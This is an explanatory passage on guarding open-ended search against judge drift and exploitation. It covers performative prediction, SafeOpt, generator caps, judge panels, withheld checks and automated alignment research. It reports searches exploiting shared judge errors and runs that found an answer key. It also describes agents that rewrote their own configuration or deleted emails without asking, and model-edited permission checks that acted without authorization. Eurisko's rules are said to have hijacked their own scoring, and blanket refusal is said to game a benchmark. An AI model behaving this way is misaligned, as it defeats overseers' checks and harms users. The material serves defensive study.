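Szpunar, Schellenberg and Pliner (2004), in *Liking and Memory for Musical Stimuli as a Function of Exposure*, played 15-second orchestral excerpts to 40 students, repeating some of them up to 32 times in one session. Half the students had to name the lead instrument, so they listened closely. These students liked the excerpts best after eight hearings, rating them an average of 4.65 on a seven-point scale. After 32 hearings, they liked them about as much as excerpts they had never heard.

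The other students followed a story in one ear while the music played quietly in the other. The more often the music had played, the more they liked it, with no sign of boredom. The material also mattered, because when students listened closely to plain sequences of piano tones, even 64 hearings did not change how much they liked them.

The timing of the repetitions may also matter. Madison and Schiölde spread nearly as many hearings over about four weeks, and liking rose. A search also shows people different stories instead of one story 32 times, so they may take longer to tire of them.

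Boredom could explain why fashions come and go. Colman, Hargreaves and Sluckin propose the preference-feedback hypothesis in *Psychological Factors Affecting Preferences for First Names*. They suggest that people like any cultural object more as it becomes familiar, then eventually less, but can avoid some objects once they tire of them. Parents stop choosing a name that has become too common, so it becomes less familiar and gradually regains its appeal. People can't avoid common words such as "chair", so liking for those words can fall without recovering.

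Colman and colleagues had 80 people in England and 80 in Australia rate either 100 men's names or 100 women's names. Some rated how common the names were in their experience, and others rated how much they liked them. People generally liked the familiar names best. In England, Peter scored 3.70 out of 4 for familiarity and 3.40 for liking, while Balthasar scored 0.25 and 0.50. The ratings showed no inverted U, although the same researchers had found one for one-syllable words using essentially the same method.

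The hypothesis would explain both results and the history of names such as Susan. In England and Wales, Susan rose from 8 in every 10,000 girls' names in 1925 to 654 in 1950, then fell to 86 in 1975.

Colman and colleagues present this as speculation and offer other explanations. For example, even the most common names may be less familiar than the most common words, so the ratings may cover only the rising side of the curve. The hypothesis also seems to require that some familiar names had already lost their appeal, since otherwise parents would have had no reason to abandon them. The English ratings show a faint sign of this. Mary and Linda were among the five most familiar women's names and scored only 2.3 and 2.4 for liking, compared with 2.9 for Anne, though both scores were still well above the average of 1.7.

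An archive also makes common things less attractive, and a permanent archive keeps them that way. A search that archived the name Susan in 1950 would still treat it as old a century later, when parents might find it fresh again. If the designer wants the search to follow fashion, the archive has to drop old entries eventually.

### Frozen and retrained judges

A judge trained on the names parents chose in 1950 would still recommend Susan in 1975, when parents chose it 87% less often. Its verdicts were once right, but the parents it learned from had changed their minds or been replaced by younger ones. Measuring a name's distance from the judge's training examples wouldn't reveal the problem, because Susan is one of those examples.

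A frozen judge can also become too strict, if people get used to strange things. Suppose new readers accept stories up to a strangeness of 2, and every point of strangeness that the search shows them raises this limit by half a point. If the search shows stories up to a strangeness of θ, then:

readers' limit = 2 + 0.5θ

A judge trained on new readers accepts stories up to a limit of 2. After reading those stories, people would accept anything up to 3, but a frozen judge still rejects everything above 2. If an engineer retrains the judge on its current readers, its limit moves to 3. The readers' limit then rises to 3.5, and further rounds of retraining move both limits towards 4. They stop there because people who read stories up to 4 accept stories up to exactly 4.

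If each point of strangeness instead raised the limit by a full point, the search would never settle. The judge's limit would rise by 2 at every retraining, and readers would always be willing to accept more strangeness.

An engineer who tests each retrained judge only on the readers it has just learned from will find it accurate every time, and won't see how far the judge and the readers have moved. Testing people who have never read the search's stories would show the shift, because their limit would still be 2. Comparing the two groups also helps to distinguish changing taste from exploitation. If regular readers like the new stories and newcomers don't, exposure is a likely explanation. If neither group likes them, the judge is probably wrong.

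### A stable point can be a bad one

Researchers use the term performative prediction for cases in which the use of a model changes the data it is later trained on. Let D(θ) be the data that people produce after an engineer starts using a judge with settings θ. A judge with settings θ* is performatively stable if:

θ* = the θ with the lowest average error on D(θ*)

A judge is stable if retraining it on the data that its own use produced gives the same judge again. In the example, a limit of 4 is stable. The resting points in the work by Wei and colleagues are similar, but there both a generator and its users' preferences have to stay unchanged after another round.

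A stable judge is the best fit to the people it has helped to shape, but the result may not be good for them. At a limit of 4, readers accept stories they would once have rejected. The judge is equally accurate whether they have acquired a taste for strange fiction or stopped objecting to something they had good reason to object to, such as cruelty.

The system can also have many stable points, some much better than others. Without outside data, Wei and colleagues' model has a stable point for each item, where the generator makes only that item. It could make only aeroplanes for users who prefer aeroplanes, or only cats for users who prefer cats. The users might have been happier with a mixture, but once the system is close to one of these points, further retraining won't bring the mixture back.

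An engineer could instead look for the performative optimum, the judge with the lowest error after allowing for its effect on people. It minimizes the error on D(θ) over all θ, so the search compares audiences as well as judges. But a judge can achieve a low error by making people easy to predict. If readers see only one kind of story until they all expect the same thing, the judge will make very few mistakes.

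Outside data can hold the judge back, as it did the generator. Suppose half of the judge's training data comes from people who have never read the search's stories. If the judge learns the average of the two groups' limits, its own limit settles at about 2.7 instead of 4. Regular readers would then accept stories up to about 3.3 and newcomers only up to 2, so the judge would be too strict for regular readers and too lenient for newcomers. If the search mainly serves newcomers, the engineer should train the judge only on data from newcomers, even though regular readers will find its choices tame.

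## Search methods that extend the accepted region cautiously

Even a judge trained on the right readers' responses will sometimes misjudge a strange new story. Designers can limit the harm by moving the search gradually toward unfamiliar stories, using several judges, having people check newly accepted stories, or keeping one judge out of the search.

To compare these safeguards, suppose a judge scores stories from 0 to 1 and the search accepts any story scoring at least 0.5. A new spy story ends with a page of praise for its own plot. The judge gives it 0.9, but readers would give it 0.3. If the search relies on this judge alone, it adds the story to the archive and builds on it in later cycles.

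### Trying only what is probably acceptable

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, designed an algorithm called SafeOpt for problems in which even one bad trial does harm. One of their tests used data on electrical stimulation of rats with spinal cord injuries, where bad settings are often painful. SafeOpt is a form of Bayesian optimization, in which a statistical model predicts the value of every option, with a margin of error, and the program uses both to choose the next trial. Applied to stories, it would work like this:

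1. The designer supplies a threshold h and a few stories that people have already accepted.
2. The model gives every story x a confidence interval, from a lower bound l(x) to an upper bound u(x).
3. The program certifies a new story x′ if some certified story x is good enough and close enough: l(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h. Here d is distance, and L is the most that a story's value can change per unit of distance.
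4. Among the certified stories, the program finds those that could be the best and those whose ratings might let it certify more. It tries whichever of these has the widest interval.
5. People rate that story, the model updates its intervals, and the cycle repeats.

If a certified story has a lower bound of 0.6, h is 0.5 and L is 1, the program certifies every story within a distance of 0.1.

A simpler variant drops L and certifies a story if its own lower bound reaches the threshold. A story predicted at 0.7 ± 0.1 has a lower bound of 0.6, so the search may try it. Suppose the model predicts 0.9 for the self-praising spy story, but with an interval of ±0.5 because nobody has rated anything like it. The lower bound is then 0.4, so the search rejects the story. It would also reject an excellent story with the same prediction, until ratings of similar stories narrowed the interval to ±0.4 or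 less.

This works only if the ratings in step 5 come from people. If the program used the judge's scores instead, it would learn to stay above 0.5 by the judge's standards, and the spy story would pass.

SafeOpt comes with a proof that, with a probability the designer chooses, it never tries an unacceptable item and eventually finds one almost as good as the best it can safely reach. The proof assumes that the starting items are acceptable, that the errors in the ratings are bounded and average zero, and that the designer knows both L and a second limit on how irregular the values are. SafeOpt can't safely reach brilliant stories if a wide band of bad ones separates them from the starting stories, so it will never find them.

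In a test on film ratings, SafeOpt very rarely recommended a film that the user had rated below the threshold, while a standard method soon did. For one user who loved *Return of the Jedi*, SafeOpt recommended *The Empire Strikes Back*, *Stargate*, *Star Wars* and *Heavy Metal*. The standard method's list was more varied, with *Star Wars*, *Men in Black*, *A Close Shave* and *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, but the user disliked the last film.

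### Where the guarantee breaks

The original formula for the intervals' width is too cautious to be much use. With ten trials, an allowed failure rate of 10% and the other constants set to 1, it gives a margin of about 171 standard deviations. Programmers have therefore used a fixed margin, such as two standard deviations, but the proof doesn't cover this.

*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) measured how often this shortcut leads to unsafe trials. It ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on an artificial problem, and 2,862 of the runs included an unsafe trial. A newer formula with the correct limit on irregularity produced no unsafe runs. When the researchers set that limit to a quarter of its true value, 1,338 runs failed, although the designer had asked for a failure rate of at most 1%. Setting the limit far too high makes the intervals so wide that the search gets stuck.

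*Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025) argues that engineers currently cannot work out this limit from what they know about a machine. Its alternative method relies only on L and the largest possible measurement error. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates the limit from data, and tests this method on simulators and a real inverted pendulum.

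Neither repair helps much with text. An engineer may know from physics how fast a motor's behaviour can change with its settings, but nobody knows this for stories. Suppose that changing one name moves a story by only 0.01 but makes it libellous, which lowers its value from 0.8 to 0.1. Then L must be at least 70, and a certified story with a lower bound of 0.6 can certify only stories within about 0.001 of it, so the search can't change even one name. A smaller L would let the search move, but the guarantee would no longer hold. Code and images have the same problem, because one wrong character can break a program and a few pixels can add an obscene word to a harmless street scene.

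### Limiting how far the generator moves

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, avoid this problem by limiting the generator instead of the distance between items. They start with an old generator whose outputs are acceptable often enough and a new one trained to earn more reward. If the old one writes item x with probability p₀(x) and the new one with probability p₁(x), the combined generator writes it with a probability proportional to:

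min(p₁(x), c · p₀(x))

The cap c limits how much more often the new generator can write something than the old one did. A language model can calculate how likely it is to write a given text, so the program can measure how far the new generator has moved from the old one. The program doesn't need to assume that similar stories get similar ratings.

The designer uses ratings of the old generator's stories to set the cap. Suppose readers reject 5 of 100 stories, and the new generator is four times as likely as the old one to write each of those five. Its expected rejection rate is then about 20%. If the designer tolerates 10%, capping this ratio at 1.7 is enough. The rejected stories then have a total weight of 5 × 1.7 = 8.5, compared with 80 for the rest, so the expected rate is 8.5 / 88.5, or about 9.6%.

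The real method also allows for chance. It starts with a low cap and raises it until the estimated rate exceeds the limit. Trying every cap and keeping the highest one that looked safe would tend to select caps whose risk the ratings happened to understate, much as a search tends to select items that its judge overrates.

Prinster and colleagues tested the method on artificial sequences that imitate the structure of biological molecules, with new feedback in every round. Without a cap, more than 80% of the outputs soon broke the rules of the test. The cap controlled this rate, and limits somewhat above 60% gave slightly better final results than no cap, probably because the search wasted fewer trials. The result shows that caution doesn't always slow a search down, although a story website couldn't tolerate 60% bad stories.

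The guarantee covers the average rejection rate, not any single item. It also applies to an exact calculation that the program has to approximate. If the old generator would write the self-praising spy story once in a million attempts and the new one once in a thousand, a cap of 1.7 reduces the new rate to about two in a million. The cap would also keep a brilliant story rare if the old generator almost never writes it.

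### Asking several judges

A panel of judges can catch errors that only some of its members make. Suppose ten judges read the spy story, and eight give it 0.9 while two object to the self-praise and give it 0.2. Whether the search accepts the story depends on how the program combines the scores:

| Rule | Eight judges give 0.9, two give 0.2 | All ten give 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.76 | 0.90 |
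| Average minus 1 × variance | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Average minus 5 × variance | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| Average minus 10 × variance | −0.11 | 0.90 |
| Lowest score | 0.20 | 0.90 |

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all of these rules are special cases or approximations of one formula:

combined score = −k · log(average of e^(−score/k))

The exact formula gives the average score when k is very large and the lowest score as k approaches zero. In between, subtracting the variance divided by 2k from the average is a good approximation if the scores follow a bell curve, but these scores form two clusters. At a k of 0.05, the exact formula gives 0.28, while the approximation gives −0.11, which is lower than any judge's score. With a panel of only five judges, the estimated variance is also typically off by about 70%, so a story near the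 threshold may pass or fail by luck.

The lowest-score rule can also reject many good stories. If each of ten judges independently rejected 5% of good stories, the panel would reject about 40% of them. Judges probably disagree most about unusual stories, so any penalty for disagreement is likely to lower the scores of novel stories the most.

In theory, the benefits can be large. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) gives an example with three options in which the worst one has the least reliable score. Trusting the scores left the system worse off than choosing at random in 39% of simulations, and allowing for their reliability cut this to 0.15%. But the example assumes the errors are independent and the system knows how large they tend to be.

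In a more realistic test, *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) used five judges to choose the best of 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. The single judge that had done best beforehand chose correct answers to 9 problems. Averaging the panel's scores gave 12 correct answers, while using the lowest score and penalizing disagreement each gave 13. No rule was reliably better than the plain average. In general, panels of five beat single judges by about 3 percentage points and overrated their chosen answers less. The weak generator produced no correct answer to most of the problems, so the benefit might be larger elsewhere.

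### When every judge makes the same mistake

If all ten judges give the spy story 0.9, every rule in the table accepts it. The story might be worth 0.9, or it might be worth 0.3 and all ten judges overrate it by 0.6. Afrin and Shihab prove that no calculation based on the scores alone can distinguish these cases. Telling them apart requires evidence from outside the panel.

Judges often make the same mistakes. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of r, the panel is equivalent to only n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a correlation of 0.39, which made nine judges equivalent to about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

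*SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt as judges, which were equivalent to 2.6 independent votes. Because the judges' errors had a correlation of 0.36, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to no more than 2.8. The correlation was 0.53 within a family of models and 0.34 between families, so a designer would gain more by adding a model from a different family than by adding another prompt. But the gain may be small, since different families still shared many errors in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), where ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent votes.

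A search can find these shared errors. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model trained against several evaluators first improved at mathematics and then got worse, while the panel's score kept rising. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues had already found in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) that panels of reward models reduce exploitation without eliminating it. Panels worked better when their members were pretrained separately (pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from general text) than when they differed only in the later stage.

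Disagreement between people should be treated differently from disagreement between learned judges. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) reduces the reward for both and reports almost no safety violations, even when the human ratings contain a lot of random noise. Reducing the reward when people disagree makes sense if they disagree because some of them made mistakes. But if the audience contains groups with opposite tastes, it would favour compromises that nobody likes best.

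### Asking people about the newest stories

Fresh human ratings provide the outside evidence that a panel lacks. Suppose the search accepts 100 stories in a round and people rate 20 of them, chosen at random. The self-praising spy story has a 20% chance of being rated. If it is, readers give it 0.3 and the program removes it before later stories can build on it. If five of the stories share the fault, the chance of finding at least one rises to 68%, and the designer can then look for the others and retrain the judge.

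The ratings have to be fresh because agreement on old examples can be misleading. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge that agreed with human labels on 80% of the 15 code directories used for tuning, but on only 51.9% of the full set of 54. If the 15 were part of the 54, the judge agreed on only about 41% of the rest. No search had selected those examples to exploit the judge, so the judge could do even worse on the newest items from a search.

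Rating 20 stories is enough to detect a serious problem but not to rule one out. Even if readers like all 20, up to 14% of the accepted stories could still be bad, at the 95% confidence level. If three people spend five minutes on each story, every round takes five hours of reading. Checking the 2,000-cycle spy-story search every 100 cycles would take 100 hours.

Rating only the stories on which the judges disagree saves time, but if all the judges overrate the spy story, they won't disagree about it and nobody will check it. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 study in which choosing examples by disagreement was no better than choosing them at random, and their own small trial was inconclusive. A random sample also shows what share of the accepted stories is bad, which a sample of disputed stories can't. A designer with time to rate both samples should keep the results separate.

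People should also rate some stories that the judge rejected. Otherwise, nobody will notice if the judge is rejecting a whole kind of story that readers would enjoy.

### A judge that the search never uses

A withheld judge scores the results, but its scores never affect what the search keeps. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to answer medical questions, using a weaker judge that checked each answer against a list of criteria. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge from another company scored the model's answers to a separate set of questions. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31% around step 240 and then fell, while the weaker judge's score for the same answers kept rising, to 72%.

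A difference in strictness alone can't explain why one score fell while the other rose. But the stronger judge's errors may have changed along with the model's writing, so people should check a sample of the answers when the scores start to diverge.

Yang and colleagues also tried to make the weaker judge harder to exploit by ignoring a random 30% or 50% of its criteria at each step. A trick that satisfies one criterion then earns nothing whenever that criterion is ignored. For the largest model, this raised the average score the stronger judge gave late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% on medical questions and from 50.4% to 57.4% on science questions, and the answers stayed more varied. But stopping the original training at its peak would have given 31.2% and 67.5%, though these figures may be slightly high because each is the best of about 30 checks. So using the stronger judge, which was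 withheld from training, to decide when to stop would probably have helped more than the random omissions did.

The stronger judge cost 20 times as much, so Yang and colleagues couldn't have used it at every step. When a program can do the checking, it is cheaper and harder to fool than a learned judge. *SeekJudge* (2026) compared judges for training agents that operate desktop software. With one existing judge, the share of tasks that the judge passed rose by 30.1 percentage points, but the share that passed a rule-based check rose by only 5.1. With the paper's own judge, the rises were 13.7 and 9.5. A third judge had the smallest gap between the two rises, but the gain on the rule-based check was only about 5 points, so a small gap doesn't guarantee much progress.

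A withheld judge does not affect the spy story at first. It might score the story 0.4, well away from the score the search used, but either judge could be wrong about a single story. If the average difference between the two judges' scores in each round grows from 0.1 to 0.3, the designer can stop the search, confirm the problem with readers and restore the archive from before the difference began to grow. This removes the spy story if the search accepted it after that point.

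The designer mustn't use the withheld judge to reject individual stories, because the search would then select for that judge's errors too. Using its score to choose the best of many runs has a milder form of this effect. The search must also have no access to the check. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes runs that found the answer key and scored 100%, while runs that didn't use it scored between 35% and 89%.

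A sample of human readers can play the same role, provided it includes newcomers as well as regular readers.

### Combining the safeguards

A sensible way to prevent exploitation is to steer the search with a varied panel of judges and use a withheld check that can stop it. The panel makes it harder for the search to exploit one judge's mistakes, and the withheld check may reveal mistakes that the whole panel shares. To limit drift, the search should extend in small steps, with people rating the newest stories before it goes further, because judges tend to make larger errors far from their data. A panel is less useful against drift, since its judges may all lack data on the same unfamiliar material.

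Most of these methods make monotony worse. SafeOpt stays near its starting items, a cap on how far the generator can move from its old version suppresses whatever that version rarely wrote, and penalties on disagreement reject unusual stories. Combining filters loses more good stories. If three filters each independently pass 80% of them, only 51% pass all three. The designer still needs a reward for novelty, ratings of some rejected stories and a check on the variety of the whole archive.

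Some safeguards also conflict. A penalty on disagreement steers the search away from disputed stories, so people never get to settle the dispute. Fresh ratings used to retrain a judge can't also test it independently, so the designer has to divide them between the two uses. Caution at one stage can also cause problems at the next. *Pessimism's Paradox* reports that more conservative initial training led to more exploitation once the model went on learning from new answers.

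A story search can avoid some of these conflicts by asking people to rate stories with uncertain predictions, and keeping those stories from both the archive and the public until someone has read them. SafeOpt refuses anything at 0.9 ± 0.5 because it was designed for trials that can hurt someone, but a paid reader loses only a few minutes on a bad story. Readers would reject the self-praising spy story but accept an excellent story with the same prediction, which would then join the archive and give the search a new starting point.

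## From acceptable outputs to safe open-ended search

Asking people to read stories that may or may not be acceptable is a low-risk way to extend a search, because a bad story does them no harm. The same approach can fail for a search that designs robots, software or chemicals. Testing a bad item may itself do damage, and people may approve a harmful item because nothing looks wrong with it yet, so a search can be unsafe even if people accept everything it produces.

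### Setting incentives instead of designing products

An engineer who wants a program to recognize faces can reward it for recognizing faces. The designers of an open-ended search can't specify in advance what it should produce, so they have to reward something else, such as novelty, and hope that this leads to useful results. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) compare the designers' role to regulating an economy or allocating research funds, and suggest that such indirect influence makes safety harder to achieve than in ordinary optimization.

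They distinguish between what the designers want, what the program rewards, and what the resulting agents pursue, all of which can differ. Evolution favours survival and reproduction, for example, and people evolved hunger because eating kept their ancestors alive. But in rich countries, obesity and drug addiction now kill more people than starvation does.

A story has no aims of its own, so in a search for stories, all that matters is whether the reward matches what the designers want. If the search produces agents that learn, the agents' aims matter too. An agent may do harm in conditions that a test didn't include, even if a judge approved everything it did in the test.

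Ecoffet and colleagues think such differences can also be good. They point out that much of what people value, such as justice and intellectual life, comes from pursuing ends other than reproduction. A search whose products could never depart from its reward might miss similar possibilities. But allowing such departures conflicts with much safety research, which tries to keep an agent's aims as close as possible to those its designers specified.

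Past attempts to control living things have had mixed results. Breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations. But an attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees", and cane toads released in Australia damaged ecosystems and failed to fix the problem they were meant to solve. One difference is that a breeder can inspect every fox before it reproduces, while nobody could inspect every toad once they were loose. This favours searches that keep every item in a closed archive until someone has checked it.

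Ecoffet and colleagues suggest measuring how predictable a search is by pausing it, making several copies and continuing each with different random choices. If nine copies produced harmless robots and the tenth produced a dangerous one, a single safe run would be weak evidence that the next would be safe.

### Finding good items without testing catastrophic ones

One of the basic problems is how a search can find desirable items without ever evaluating a catastrophic one. Ecoffet and colleagues call this "selective discovery" and propose two benchmarks for it.

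One benchmark uses the Innovation Engine, the archive search that evolves an image for each of many categories. The designers give the program lists of wanted and unwanted categories. By choosing which stored images become parents, the program has to find high-scoring images for the wanted categories without ever finding one for an unwanted category. If the designers want violins but no rifles, the program could avoid parents that look at all like rifles, but one of those might have been the ancestor of the best violin. The benchmark would measure how much good work the program loses through such caution, and since the images are harmless, researchers could count the failures safely.

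In the simpler benchmark, a program must find as many new ways of controlling a robot as possible without ever testing one that crashes the robot into a wall. Ordinary novelty search detects a crash only by running the controller, and here a single crash is a failure. The program therefore has to predict crashes from earlier trials, and its predictions are likely to be least accurate for the most novel controllers. SafeOpt solves a version of this problem, but only if the designers know how irregular the outcomes can be.

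"Never" is a demanding standard for a long search. If each trial independently has the same small chance p of a crash, the chance of getting through n trials without one is (1 − p)ⁿ:

| Chance of a crash per trial | 100 trials | 10,000 trials | 1,000,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 0.005% | almost 0 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.9% | 90% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.99% | 99% | 37% |

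A million trials is a realistic number for a search. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) note in *Position: Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* that FunSearch, a system that searches for useful programs, took about a million iterations to discover a new rule for packing items into bins. Bad packing rules are harmless, but if one output in a million were catastrophic, a search of that length would probably produce at least one.

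Testing also can't establish such a low rate in advance. To show with 95% confidence that crashes happen less than once in a million trials, engineers would need about three million trials without a crash. They usually have to rely on something other than sampling, such as a physical barrier, a proof or a simulator.

Crashes in a simulator are harmless, but the simulator may be wrong about the real world. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest studying this problem with two simulators, running the search in the cruder one and using the more accurate one as a stand-in for reality. If a controller is safe in the first but crashes in the second, researchers have found the kind of error that would matter in the real world.

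### Why approval is a weak guide to safety

A listener can tell within seconds that a song is unpleasant and turn it off with no lasting harm. A judge trained on such reactions learns from people who have experienced the fault they are reporting. But the fault in a harmful design may appear long after people have given their opinion, and they may not be able to undo the damage.

Sheth and colleagues describe two reported incidents with OpenClaw AI agents, which can act on a user's behalf. One agent set up a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the resulting change in behaviour for two weeks. Another began deleting a user's emails after its memory filled up and the program discarded an instruction to ask first, and the user couldn't stop it remotely. People who rated either agent on its first day might have had no reason to object.

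Even when people can recognize the harm, an average hides how bad the worst cases are. Compare two imaginary searches:

| | Story search | Chemical search |
|---|---|---|
| Share of items that are good | 90% | 99.9% |
| Cost of each bad item | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| Average cost per item | 0.1 | 1,000 |

The chemical search has the higher approval rate but does 10,000 times as much damage. If its bad items also look good, its approval rate rises to 100% and the damage stays the same. Checking a random sample would help little, because if one item in 1,000 is dangerous, a random sample of 20 will contain no dangerous items 98% of the time.

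People also reject safe things. As far as we know, the highly novel proposals that grant evaluators marked down were not dangerous. A judge trained on approval can therefore be too strict about strange but harmless ideas and too lenient about harmful ones that look ordinary.

For the same reason, a ceiling on novelty is not a safety limit. The inverted U describes how liking changes with novelty, and we have no reason to expect harm to follow the same curve. A well-known poison is dangerous, and a bizarre new chess opening is harmless. Novelty matters for safety mainly because people and learned judges have less information about unfamiliar items, so they estimate harm less reliably.

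A designer could train a separate judge to predict harm instead of approval. Harm is the right thing to predict, but severe accidents are rare, so the judge would have few examples to learn from, and none of any kind of accident that has never happened.

### Safety checks that go out of date

Sheth and colleagues argue that safety in an open-ended system is something to check repeatedly, because later items differ from the ones that passed earlier tests. They write h(A) for the harm that an item A does and M(t) for what an observer has learned by time t. The estimated risk is then the expected harm given that knowledge:

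R(t, A) = E[h(A) | M(t)]

An item counts as acceptably safe if this estimate is at most some threshold ε. A safety certificate fails if an item soon after time t meets the threshold but a later one exceeds it. For example, a robot design with an estimated risk of 0.01 passes a threshold of 0.05, but one of its descendants might have a risk of 0.2.

This definition covers a later design that an observer would recognize as risky if they could inspect it, but not a design with an estimated risk of 0.01 and a true risk of 0.2. The second case is more troubling for a learned judge, because the search would accept the design.

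An item can also become dangerous without changing. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models repeatedly edit small programs that were supposed to check for permission before acting. The original programs checked on every request. Some edited versions saved time by storing the answer until a version number changed, and passed all the early tests.

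After four rounds of editing, the researchers introduced a new rule that let permission depend on something outside the program, such as a grant that someone could withdraw without changing the version number. Of 24 programs edited by GPT-5.6 Sol, 22 then acted without permission, while the original programs remained correct. Edits by two other models did not cause this problem, although one of those models tended to produce programs that failed to do permitted work.

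An archive can prolong such a failure. In a second experiment with 48 archives, a rule that chose programs by their old scores kept selecting unsafe ones in 22, even though each of those 22 also contained a correct program. When the researchers reran the tests and updated the scores, the search selected correct programs in all 48. New combinations of events still exposed unsafe behaviour in three of the 48, compared with 25 under the old scores. A story archive has the same weakness if readers' standards change, but the result is a dull or offensive story instead of an unauthorized action.

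Sheth and colleagues suggest several limits, such as keeping a search within a set distance of behaviour known to be safe, or capping the increase in complexity from one item to the next. A distance limit would probably not have caught the permission shortcut, because that shortcut could be a small edit. Limits on complexity seem more useful for keeping items simple enough for people to check.

They also describe a three-way trade-off between speed, novelty and safety, in which improving any two makes the third worse. They recommend accepting weaker safety guarantees in art and games than in robotics or drug discovery. That advice is sensible, but the trade-off is less strict than they suggest. Prinster and colleagues found that a moderate cap on a generator slightly improved its results, because the generator wasted fewer trials. The trade-off should apply fully only when a search has no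 such waste.

### When a system can change its own standards

A search that discovers a new kind of thing may also need a new way to judge it. Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, call the difficulty of finding one the "verifier gap". A fixed evaluator can't properly score something it was never designed to represent. Before physicists had the concept of entropy, for example, no test could have measured how useful that concept would become.

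Cao and Yang divide AI systems into four levels. Systems at the lowest level answer questions within a fixed set of concepts, and those at the next level use a fixed test to improve their answers. Third-level systems can add some concepts of their own, though people still supply the standards of success. A top-level system could invent concepts and revise its own standards, but Cao and Yang find no clear example of one.

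They acknowledge that the ability that would make such a system open-ended would also make it hard to constrain. It might drift from its original purpose or learn to satisfy a provisional test it had written itself. Eurisko, a program Douglas Lenat described in 1983, was an early example of this kind of problem. It could revise its own rules of thumb, including the ones for deciding what was worth pursuing, and some of these rules gained credit by taking over the criterion that scored them.

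This differs from retraining a story judge, where an engineer decides when to retrain and what data to use. A designer could keep a similar safeguard by letting the system propose new standards of quality while people control a separate test for harm. But a fixed test for harm also has the verifier gap, since it can't detect a danger that nobody thought to include, and it may become outdated. If the system could revise the test, it might remove a protection, so people have to keep revising it themselves, which limits how fast the search can safely go.

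*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a 2026 survey, argues that adaptation can change how safe an agent is. Hughes and colleagues conclude that researchers should work on safety and open-endedness together, because the right safeguards may depend on how the system works.

### Automated researchers with a floor on novelty

The nearest practical trial of these ideas comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They used AI agents to look for ways to train other language models to behave better. Each team of five agents worked on one of ten faults, such as sycophancy (giving in to a user's false belief) or power seeking. A cycle went like this:

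1. An agent read a survey of earlier research and the team's results so far, then wrote a short paper proposing a training method.
2. A monitor checked that the code obeyed the rules, which included a ban on using benchmark data or copying answers from a stronger model.
3. The agent used the method to train a small language model for about 30 minutes.
4. A separate program tested the trained model on several safety benchmarks and on general ability. It disqualified any method that clearly damaged general ability.
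5. The result went to the whole team, and the agent started again.

For each benchmark, the program calculated how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved:

share achieved = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

It then combined these shares with a geometric mean, so an agent couldn't make up for a failure on one benchmark by doing very well on the others. For example, a method that scored 0.9 on two benchmarks and 0 on a third would have an ordinary average of 0.6 but a geometric mean of 0.

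In two extra runs, the agents could train a model only if a judge rated their proposal above 60 out of 100 for surprise. The judge searched the web and considered whether a researcher who knew the literature would predictably have come up with the method. The agents could resubmit as often as they liked, though each rejection cost them a turn. The outcome, compared with the ordinary runs, was as follows:

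| | Sycophancy | Power seeking |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty of the winning method | 39 → 64 | 42 → 66 |
| Benchmark score | Better | About the same |
| Separate behavioural audit | Worse | Much better |

In the audit, another AI system tried to provoke bad behaviour from the trained model in conversation. After training with the novel method, the model was only slightly less sycophantic than before.

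The rise in novelty is expected because the judge rejected anything it rated too obvious. The other results are more informative, but they come from one run per fault, so chance could explain some of the differences. They do show that a method can be more novel and score better on the benchmarks while doing worse in an independent check.

The judge here enforced a minimum level of novelty, whereas the judge in a bounded novelty search enforces a maximum. This judge's mistakes are much less dangerous. The agents waste half an hour of training if it passes an obvious idea, and lose a turn if it rejects a good one. Because the benchmarks and ability checks determined what counted as success, the trial is evidence that designers can demand novelty without letting a novelty judge decide what is acceptable, but not that a judge can safely set the outer limit.

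The number of benchmarks used to judge success also matters. When Chen and colleagues had a team improve its score on a single test of resistance to hidden instructions, the winning method achieved 71% of the possible improvement on that test, but 2% and −12% on two related tests that the team had not used. In another experiment, agents tried to make a model refuse harmful requests. A model can do well on a benchmark for this by refusing almost everything, so a check for excessive refusal was also necessary. Methods that failed the check achieved 80% of the possible improvement on one benchmark, compared with 29% for those that passed.

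Without a strong push for novelty, the agents mostly converged. Across all runs, 98% of the proposals for sycophancy trained a model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and 95% of those for power seeking trained it on pairs of better and worse answers. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues gave each of five agents a different human idea for resisting jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules), but the extra variety disappeared within about 20 proposals. By the second half of the runs, the variety was about 0.4 bits out of a possible 3, roughly what it would be if 92% of proposals used one type of method and the rest all used another.

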